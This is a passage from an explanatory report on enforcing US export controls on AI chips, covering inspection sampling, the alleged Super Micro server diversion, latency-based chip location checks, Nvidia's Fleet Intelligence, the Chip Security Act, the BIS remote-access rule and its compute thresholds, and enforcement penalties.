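chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10 per cent of servers are missing, the chance that all 30 servers in a random sample are where they should be is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The sample therefore has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing server. If only 1 per cent are missing, that chance falls to about 26 per cent.

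| Share missing | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

An inspector can estimate the sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap by dividing three by the share of missing servers that would cause concern. If that share is 1 per cent, the sample is 300 servers. At a large site, the total number of servers hardly affects this figure. At a small site, the chance of finding a gap is somewhat higher than the table shows, because each server the inspector checks leaves fewer unseen. If 6 of 60 servers are missing, a sample of 30 finds a gap almost 99 per cent of the time.

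If all 30 sampled servers are in place, the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence only that less than about 9.5 per cent of the total is missing. At the site with 1,250 servers, nearly 120 servers, or about 950 chips, could still be missing. The same inspection could be adequate for a regulator worried about the disappearance of a whole data centre, but useless for one trying to stop chips from being diverted a few at a time.

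The arithmetic also holds only if the inspector chooses servers at random. If the missing servers all come from one hall and the host leads the inspector round another, the inspector can check 300 servers and find nothing wrong. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a host could otherwise move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive.

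The assumption that matters most is that the inspector can recognise a missing server. If something else stands in its place, the inspector has to notice the substitution. Suppose this happens with probability *d*. The formula becomes

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

If 10 per cent of the servers are fakes and the inspector recognises every fake examined, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of revealing at least one. That chance falls to 79 per cent if the inspector recognises half of the fakes examined, and to 26 per cent if the inspector recognises one in ten, the same as if only 1 per cent of the servers had been missing. An inspector who only counts cases has no chance of finding a fake, even after counting every case on the site, because *d* is zero.

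### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors say that something like this happened to servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 they charged three people associated with the company, but not the company itself, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The three include Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro.

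According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), the alleged scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its thresholds. Patel (2026) adds in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the servers allegedly held Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips and went to a shell company in Southeast Asia before going on to customers in China.

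A count in August 2025 came to 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators used non-working substitutes to pass for servers that had already left for China. They also allege that conspirators put the serial numbers of real servers on substitutes before a US government inspection in December 2025.

If the allegations are right, the August count failed because counting could not distinguish real servers from substitutes that looked like them. Counting more servers would not have helped, but testing a few might have. If half of the 2,107 had been substitutes, an inspector who ran a short job on five chosen at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent, or 21 servers, had been substitutes, the inspector would have needed to test about 280. Large frauds are easy to find by running jobs on the servers, which is presumably why the alleged effort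 went into making the substitutes look real.

Checking the electricity meter might also have helped. At full load, 2,107 working servers would draw about 21 megawatts, even if each used only the 10.2 kilowatts of an H100 server. If the servers were supposed to be in storage, the meter reading would not have helped, but someone could then have asked why so much expensive equipment was idle.

A count also has to match the seller's books. At an assumed price of $300,000 to $500,000 each, 2,107 servers would be worth about $630 million to $1.05 billion, less than half of the sum in the charges. An auditor who accepted all 2,107 as genuine would still have had to ask about the rest of that sum.

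The alleged relabelling defeats the more careful check of comparing serial numbers. That check exposes borrowed servers if the labels are accurate, but an inspector who reads the numbers off the cases can't tell whether each label belongs to the server it is on. To get around this, the inspector can obtain the number electronically from the hardware, in a form that only the genuine chip can produce, and compare it with the manufacturer's list. According to Patel, investigators obtained surveillance footage of the alleged relabelling, so at least part of the evidence came from cameras, which an ordinary inspection does not have.

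The case also bears on who should inspect. A server maker knows more about its machines than anyone else, but prosecutors allege that one of the company's founders took part. If so, an outside inspector could not have safely relied on the company to vouch for the customer or arrange the visit.

On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the country, and to a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the case. Sun's plea does not prove the allegations against Liaw, and a trial may change the account of what the inspectors saw.

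### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

Even a perfect inspection establishes only where a server was on one day. A remote check can take place every day, and it uses a simple physical fact: no signal travels faster than light. The check works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
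3. The server stops the clock and uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from sending a reply recorded earlier. The distance follows from

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

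Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Each additional millisecond of round-trip time raises that limit by about 100 kilometres.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. It doesn't rule out Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which are both less than 1,000 kilometres away, but a reply within 1 millisecond would. With several trusted servers in different places, the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each, which narrows the area further.

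Confirming a chip's location is harder in other locations. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam. Ordinary network delays could easily take up that time.

Most errors make the chip seem farther away than it is. Cables follow roads and coastlines, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 300 kilometres away might reply in 8 milliseconds, which allows for a distance of up to 800 kilometres. The bound is still true but less informative. Whoever runs the check can improve it by sending a hundred requests and using the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to establish the bound.

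A slow reply proves almost nothing about where a chip is. One would expect a delay of 60 milliseconds from a chip in Shanghai, but also from a chip in Johor on a badly configured network. The check can confirm that a chip is near a certain place, but not that it has gone somewhere else.

A few errors work in the other direction and could make a distant chip seem close:

- Signals travel through air, and through some special fibres, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. Against someone willing to pay for such a link, 10 milliseconds guarantees only 1,500 kilometres.
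- The operator may subtract too much for the time the chip takes to sign. If it assumes 4 milliseconds and the chip needs only 1, the calculated distance is 300 kilometres too short.
- If someone managed to copy the secret key out of a chip, a different device in a permitted place could reply on its behalf.

The last possibility is the most serious because better timing does not prevent it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a report in Tech Times, warns that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. This would presumably be worth the effort for thousands of chips but not for a handful.

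The same article cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres. Singapore, Johor Bahru in Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam all lie within about 60 kilometres of one another. Moving a chip from Johor Bahru to Batam is a reexport, and since November 2026 it may need a licence, but a location check could easily miss the move. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it.

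### When a chip does not reply

A missing reply is only a possible sign that a chip has been diverted. The chip may be in China behind a firewall, but it may also be switched off, broken, in a warehouse, or in a secure facility that its owner keeps off the internet.

The length and pattern of the silence are more informative. Suppose 2 per cent of a company's 10,000 chips fail to reply on an average day because of repairs and network faults. A different 200 silent chips each day is little cause for concern. If the same 200 have been silent for three months, the owner should explain why, and if all of them came in one delivery, an inspector should probably visit to check on them. A sensible rule might give the owner two weeks to bring a silent chip online or show it to an auditor, after which the chip would count as unverifiable.

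Chips in storage are the hardest to check. Nvidia said it had found Megaspeed's missing hardware in warehouses, but a location check could not have confirmed this because boxed chips have no power. A seller could ask a customer to connect a random sample of the boxed servers for an hour, which would be inconvenient but much less work than connecting all of them.

Anyone who runs such a system also needs a list of the chips that should respond. Without one, they would not notice that a chip sent straight from the factory to a smuggler had never responded. Remote checks therefore depend on the same sales records as a physical count.

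### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025, at first presenting it as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

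A year later, Nvidia described the tool quite differently. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". It called this part of an expansion of its compliance programmes. The software is free, and Nvidia says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software assesses location from data the server reports about itself and from the delay in its communications.

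Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Voltgrid News points out that the company has not said when the requirement begins, which models it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. The announcement also leaves open whether BIS will receive the data outside an audit.

Voltgrid News reports that attestation, the signed statement by which a chip identifies itself, works in this tool only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For an H100 or H200, Nvidia would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as data the server reports. Those two models make up much of what companies exported in the first years of the controls.

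The requirement also depends on who the customer is. It applies to neoclouds outside the United States, so it does not seem to cover a Californian company that buys servers in the United States and leases them abroad, as RiCloud planned to do. It does not clearly cover distributors either, and chips have most often gone missing at the distributor stage of the supply chain.

Even so, the software should make one common kind of diversion harder. A neocloud that sold a tenth of its chips to a buyer in Shenzhen would have to explain why those chips had stopped replying. Before November 2026, it would usually have had to account for them only if an inspector visited, which might never happen.

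### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make checks like these a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, using techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

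The bill's definition is much broader than its name, which suggests a device inside the chip. It includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possibilities: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and signals from the chip, which it calls the toughest option. The Commerce Department would choose. Requiring company attestations might add little to the signed statements that exporters already collect, while requiring signals would create the first compulsory system for locating AI chips.

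Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that the deadlines are too long and became longer after the first draft. The deadlines are maximums, so the department could act sooner. The March text would also apply to older chips only when someone reexports or transfers them. An H100 that has been in the same Malaysian data centre since 2023 would not be covered until its owner sold it or moved it to another country.

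*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that congressional negotiators moved in July 2026 to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on December 3, shortly before the committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

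On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill includes all three measures. Congress was on track to pass it within days. Exporters have no duty under the Act until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

### Whether the checks should be compulsory

Supporters can point out that a voluntary system mostly attracts companies with nothing to hide. A smuggler will not install tracking software unless the seller insists, and a seller that insists when others don't may lose the order to a competitor. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage among sellers subject to US rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, wants officials to know which country each chip goes to and says "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

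Remote checks would also help with the shortage of inspectors. A system that checked a million chips once a day would have to handle about 12 replies a second, which is easy for a computer, while 150 visits a year could cover only a small part of the same fleet. Officials could send their few inspectors to the places where chips had stopped replying. If the allegations are true, the Super Micro case supports combining remote checks with visits, because neither a label nor an empty case can produce a genuine chip's signature.

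The industry's broadest objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, disputes this. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do it, but had never put that in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

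Nvidia's own requirement of November 30 makes the objection harder to sustain, at least for its newer chips. But the two sides may be talking about different tasks. Finding a chip is mostly a software task if its owner wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it may well be infeasible if the owner has disconnected the chip or paid experts to extract its key. The March text partly allows for this, since it calls for only what is practicable.

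**Security.** Hackers might attack any feature that lets an outsider communicate with a chip. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. A few days earlier, Chinese officials had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegations. Foreign customers might reasonably worry that if a chip can report its location to the US government, the government could also control it remotely.

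The main reply is that a location check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a random number. It need not accept commands or disclose the customer's data. The March text requires a way to verify diversion, which is possible without a kill switch. Outside experts could also inspect the software, and Martin notes that Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project. This answers the objection to the basic check fairly well, but not the worry that a later law might require more once the system exists. A flaw in code that runs on every chip would also affect many customers at once.

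A cloud company may object on privacy grounds to its supplier, or a foreign government, knowing how many chips it has at each site and how heavily it uses them. Competitors could use the data to tell when the company was expanding, and a military customer might object to any record. The design of the check could address much of this. The check requires only the chip's identity and the delay of its reply, so an operator could leave out performance data. An independent body could hold the detailed records and tell BIS only whether each chip was within its permitted area. Customers who cannot connect their chips to the internet could accept inspections instead, which the March text allows. The privacy objection is stronger against tools that also monitor performance, such as Fleet Intelligence.

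The technical part of the system is probably cheap. If the trusted servers and staff cost $10 million a year and the system covered a million chips, that would be $10 per chip a year, compared with about $45,000 for a GB300. Delay and lost sales could cost far more. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. He worried that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Buyers who resent the checks may also turn to Chinese chips, which would hurt the United States as well as Nvidia.

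The size of that cost will depend on what customers get in return. If BIS added location checks to all its existing requirements, an honest buyer in Malaysia would have more to do. If it gave faster licences to buyers whose chips reliably responded to the checks, the same buyer might be better off overall. Rudometkin said that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval.

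## Counting computing power that is used remotely

BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 treated cloud computing as outside the EAR, which was consistent with its position on software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley's account of the November 2026 rule, a company could host commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let people abroad use it. BIS did not consider this an export as long as those people could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

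BIS began to control AI chips eight years after the 2014 opinion. The new controls restricted who could receive a chip, but the opinions still allowed almost anyone to use one remotely.

If a company in Shenzhen uses an H100 in Johor remotely all day, the chip still has the right serial number, belongs to the company named in the export papers and responds to location checks from Johor. Only the operator's customer records show who gets the computing power.

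### What section 744.24 controls

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a company to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS still controls the chips and not the computing service, although some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old cloud opinions without entirely overturning them.

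Under the new restrictions, where the customer is headquartered matters much more than where the data centre is. The restrictions cover a Norwegian data centre with a large customer from Beijing, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. They apparently do not cover a data centre in Virginia, because chips that never leave the United States are not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

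A seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale, and knowledge has its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness of a high probability. If a server maker has read that a data centre in Johor signed a big Chinese tenant, it can't treat the next order from that data centre as routine. Even an order for a single server could need a licence because, as Morrison Foerster describes the rule, the threshold applies to the computing power the data centre provides.

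The EAR normally don't apply to a foreign-made product if its controlled US content is below a set share of its value. Foreign server makers cannot use this exemption here if they know of a prohibited end use, so a covered American chip is still controlled after it is built into a Taiwanese server.

The data centre itself may need a licence after the chips have been delivered. Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and rents them all to a Shenzhen company in January 2027. The chips have not moved, but a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, and BIS now treats the rental as such a change. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The server maker that sold the chips in 2025 did not break this rule, because it did not know they would be rented to the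 Shenzhen company.

The control also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents 900 H100s and sublets them to the same Shenzhen company, the operator in Kuala Lumpur is still supplying a Chinese customer. Whether the operator has knowledge of this will depend largely on what it asked the Singaporean company.

### The threshold in chips

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in aggregate. With the unrounded TPP of an H100, 15,824, the limit is

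12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Nvidia's model before the H100) | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

Running 758 H100s takes about 1 megawatt, not counting cooling, so an operator that checks only sites above the 10-megawatt marker in BIS's 2025 guidance would miss many rentals that now need a licence.

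TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do, so a customer can stay below the limit and still use a great deal of computing power over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 758 H100s, though leading models now need far more computing power.

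It is unclear whether an operator should count the computing power a customer has reserved, its peak use or its average use. BIS refers in one place to a data centre that will provide "access to a significant volume of computing power", which suggests the capacity open to the customer, and in another to "providing significant volumes of compute", which could mean the amount delivered. Whether an operator needs a licence could easily depend on which measure it uses. If a customer reserves 1,000 H100s, uses 800 at its busiest and averages 500, the three totals are 15.8 million, 12.7 million and 7.9 million TPP. A cautious operator would count the reserved capacity, partly because the contract fixes it in advance, while the average is known only after the rental ends.

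It is similarly unclear whether computing power rented by several customers at one site should be added together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", but Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s, each is below 12 million TPP, but their total is well above it. Adding them up is also safer here.

### Linked data centres

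The 12 million TPP threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between linked facilities.

For instance, an operator might rent chips to one Shenzhen company at two sites:

| Site | Chips | TPP | Share of the threshold |
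|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 450 H100s | 7.12 million | 59% |
| Bangkok | 180 B200s | 6.48 million | 54% |
| Both | 630 chips | 13.60 million | 113% |

If the sites are linked, the operator needs a licence. It could get back under the limit by withdrawing 102 of the H100s or 45 of the B200s. If the sites are not linked, neither reaches the threshold. An operator that only counted chips might also misjudge whether it needs a licence, because 630 is below 758.

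*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system in which two data centres 83 kilometres apart work as one cluster over 12 strands of optical fibre. The system is unrelated to the export rule, but it is a clear example of facilities acting as a unified whole. Two sites that share only a billing system are probably not linked. Many cloud companies fall between these two cases because they copy backups between sites and use software that can move a customer's jobs when one site is full. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

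A customer might still rent just under the limit from many unconnected operators. Twenty rentals of 750 H100s would give it 15,000 chips, and no single operator would see more than its own 750. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between sites would slow them down. It would work much better for running trained models, since each site can answer users' requests by itself.

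### Recommender systems and existing customers

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption matters commercially because large Chinese retail and video companies use many chips abroad for this purpose.

The same H100 can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, which complicates the count for an operator. A customer with 1,200 H100s might say that 500 are for recommendations and 700 for other work. If the operator may subtract the 500, the rest come to 11.1 million TPP and need no licence. If the exemption covers only data centres or customers that do nothing else, the full 19 million counts. The operator would want the split written into the contract, with the two groups of chips kept apart.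 Usage patterns can also help, since demand for recommendations tends to rise and fall with the number of people online, while a long training run keeps its chips busy day and night. This evidence is imperfect because companies also train recommender systems.

BIS gave data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to these customers before the rule came out 90 days to obtain a licence. They must have one by February 17, 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so a slow decision could force an operator to suspend a customer it would later have permission to serve. BIS says it will review applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

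The threat concerns future exports, which suggests that BIS expects to influence operators through their need for more chips. That should work on a growing cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next model, but less well on an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

### Separate accounts for chips and for use

An auditor can avoid a good deal of confusion by keeping two accounts, one for where each chip is and one for who uses it. A rental changes only the second:

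| Situation | Chip account | Use account |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company rented chips in Johor in 2025 | In place in Johor | Remote Chinese use, generally lawful at the time |
| The rental is above the threshold and has a licence | In place in Johor | Remote Chinese use, licensed |
| The rental is above the threshold and lacks a required licence | In place in Johor | Remote Chinese use, unlicensed |
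| Someone smuggles the chips from Johor to Shenzhen | Diverted to Shenzhen | Local Chinese use |
| The chips are missing from Johor | Unverifiable | Unknown |

The third case is a diversion in the sense that the chips serve a use the rules did not permit. But nobody has smuggled them, so they should not be included in a total of smuggled chips. If a data centre in Johor has 2,000 H100s and rents 900 of them to a Chinese company, an analyst who counts all 2,000 in Malaysia and also adds the 900 to China's total will count 2,900 chips instead of 2,000.

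To estimate the computing power available to Chinese companies on a given date, an analyst can add the chips in China, however they got there, to the chips abroad that Chinese companies are renting. This counts each chip once. Missing chips can be counted twice if they are treated as both rented and smuggled. For example, if an analyst assumed that Chinese companies rented all 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported, and then added the 50,000 missing chips as smuggled, the total would be 186,000.

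The use account also needs a measure of time. A company that rents 900 H100s for a year receives as much computing as one that rents 3,600 for three months, about 7.9 million chip-hours in both cases. For a mixture of models, the auditor can convert to H100-equivalents first:

H100-equivalent hours = number of chips × (TPP of the chip ÷ 15,824) × hours.

This total helps judge what a customer could have trained, but it can't replace the figure for the threshold. The two companies in the example have the same total in chip-hours, although the second had four times as much capacity at once.

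Most of the information is already in an operator's commercial records, though perhaps not in one place:

| Question | Records the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Registration papers, headquarters, and owners up to the ultimate parent |
| Is it renting for someone else? | A declaration from any reseller, with the names and parent companies of its own customers |
| How much can it use? | The contract, and logs of the chips allocated, by model, with start and end times |
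| How much did it use? | Peak and average use, and total chip-hours |
| Do the payer and users match the contract? | Payment accounts, login records and network addresses |
| Is the work exempt? | The customer's description of its recommender system, and usage logs for those chips |
| Are the sites linked? | Network diagrams, and logs of jobs or data moved between sites |
| When did the use change? | Dated amendments to contracts, and any licence with its conditions |

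Invoices provide an easy first check. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s costs about $17 million a year. An operator could start by examining every customer that pays more than a few million dollars, and groups of smaller customers that share a parent company or a bank account.

Network addresses are weaker evidence. Someone in Shenzhen can connect through a server in Singapore, and an engineer from an American company may log in while visiting Beijing. Ownership records matter more because the rule depends on where a company is headquartered.

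### Arguments over the rule

BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of the older rules on sales to Chinese companies abroad. It says computing power on this scale can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

The argument is persuasive for training, because the finished model is the same whether the company owned the chips or rented them. But renting leaves the chips outside China, where an operator can cut off the customer and officials can ask for its records. If the rule pushes Chinese companies towards smuggled chips instead, the United States loses that influence. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expects that Chinese AI companies may move training to China and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

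Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and the rule came out as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. These circumstances may help explain why some of the rule's terms are unclear, though they don't make the rule wrong.

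Wiley says US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access before November 2026. This supports Morrison Foerster's doubts about BIS's statements on older projects. An operator that relied on two published opinions would have a strong defence if BIS accused it of a violation merely for renting out chips.

Some old rentals may still have been illegal for other reasons. The operator might have lied in a licence application, or a seller might have known that the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence. An auditor should enter a 2025 rental as lawful remote use unless there is evidence of another violation like these.

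AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Delayed contracts may still go ahead with a licence, so the lasting loss could be much smaller. Operators also have reason to object to the uncertainty, because they must decide which chips to count and which sites are linked before they know how BIS will interpret the rule on either point. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for the industry to raise with BIS.

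**Effects on host countries.** Malaysia and Thailand have data centres that Chinese companies use to train models, so they could lose customers and investment from restrictions on rentals that the United States had long treated as outside its controls. Their governments could also object that the United States is deciding whom a Malaysian company may serve from a data centre in Malaysia. The United States answers that the chips remain subject to its rules wherever they are, and that operators can still serve Chinese customers with other chips.

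BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to issue the rule without first asking for public comments, Johnson reports. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. That is 29 days before existing data centres must have their licences, so many operators will have to choose between applying for a licence and dropping customers before BIS has answered their questions.

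## Tracing suspect shipments and using enforcement powers

Most checks on delivered chips require someone's consent. When a buyer or reseller refuses, BIS and the Justice Department can demand records, seize goods and bring charges. Those powers are strongest inside the United States, but many of the chips in question are abroad.

### From a tip to a held shipment

An investigation can begin when an employee reports a forged contract, a bank reports an unusual payment, an end-use check finds nobody at the address, or a sale falls through. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly used a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" to buy servers for China through false buyers in Thailand. In October 2023, one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence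 for China. A company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

Neither order led to a delivery of chips, but each left a buyer's name and a set of documents. According to the court records, one partner told another to delete every reference to China from a sales pitch, adding that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026.

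If the goods have not left, the seller can keep them. BIS can also send a company a notice that it needs a licence for a particular product or buyer, even if the general rules require none. If the goods are already at an American port, BIS and customs officers can detain them. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which would stop the suspect company's other exports too.

| Power | What officials need | Whom or what it reaches |
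|---|---|---|
| Licence notice | BIS's judgement that the risk of a prohibited use or diversion is too high | Future sales by the company that receives it |
| Detention of a shipment | Grounds to suspect a violation | Goods in the United States |
| BIS subpoena | An investigation to which the records are relevant | People and companies under US jurisdiction |
| Search warrant | Probable cause and a judge's approval | Premises, phones and accounts in the United States |
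| Request to a foreign government | That government's agreement, and often a similar offence in its own law | Records, goods and suspects in that country |
| Civil forfeiture | Proof that a link between the property and an offence is more likely than not | Goods and money that officials can seize |
| Civil penalty | Proof that a violation is more likely than not | Anyone bound by the EAR, though BIS may struggle to collect abroad |
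| Prosecution | Proof of a wilful violation beyond reasonable doubt | Defendants whom the United States can arrest or extradite |

### Following the goods and the money

Investigators ask the seller for its orders, serial numbers, emails and records of customer checks. If the seller ignores a BIS subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply. Investigators then compare four names: the buyer on the invoice, the recipient in the US export filing, the importer in the destination country's customs records, and whoever paid. In an ordinary sale these match, or the seller can explain why they don't, for example because a parent company paid for its subsidiary's servers.

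Payment records are often easier to get than foreign customs records. Most dollar transfers between foreign companies pass through an American bank, which must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. The Justice Department can also subpoena a foreign bank that holds an account at an American one. Payment records can help identify fake customers, because it is harder to arrange a $20 million payment from a Malaysian customer than to invent one.

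U.S. investigators need the host country's help to search a warehouse abroad, such as one in Johor, Malaysia, or to question its manager. That country may have no law against exporting an American chip to China, so it may instead prosecute people for the false statements that made the sale possible. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where their servers would end up. Malaysia has been able to act against the exports more directly since July 2025, when it began requiring advance notice and a permit to export American AI chips.

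Once officials seize chips, an auditor should record them separately, with the seizure date and serial numbers, because they are no longer missing and never reached the illegal buyer. The government still has to win a forfeiture case to keep them, and an owner who did not know about the offence can contest the forfeiture.

### Civil and criminal penalties

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. Twice the transaction value is larger for any sale above about $187,000. One server with eight H100s usually costs more than that, so the fixed sum rarely sets the maximum for data-centre sales.

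In February 2026 BIS announced the maximum penalty, $252 million, against the American chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials for illegal shipments to China worth $126 million. Gerut puts BIS's penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. At least $347 million of that came from two cases that were not about smuggled AI chips, those against Applied Materials and Cadence, which makes chip design software.

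In a criminal case, each wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, which carries up to 10 years, and money laundering, which carries up to 20. BIS can also bring a civil case over the same shipment, even against a seller who was deceived.

### The evidence in Los Angeles, Tampa and Houston

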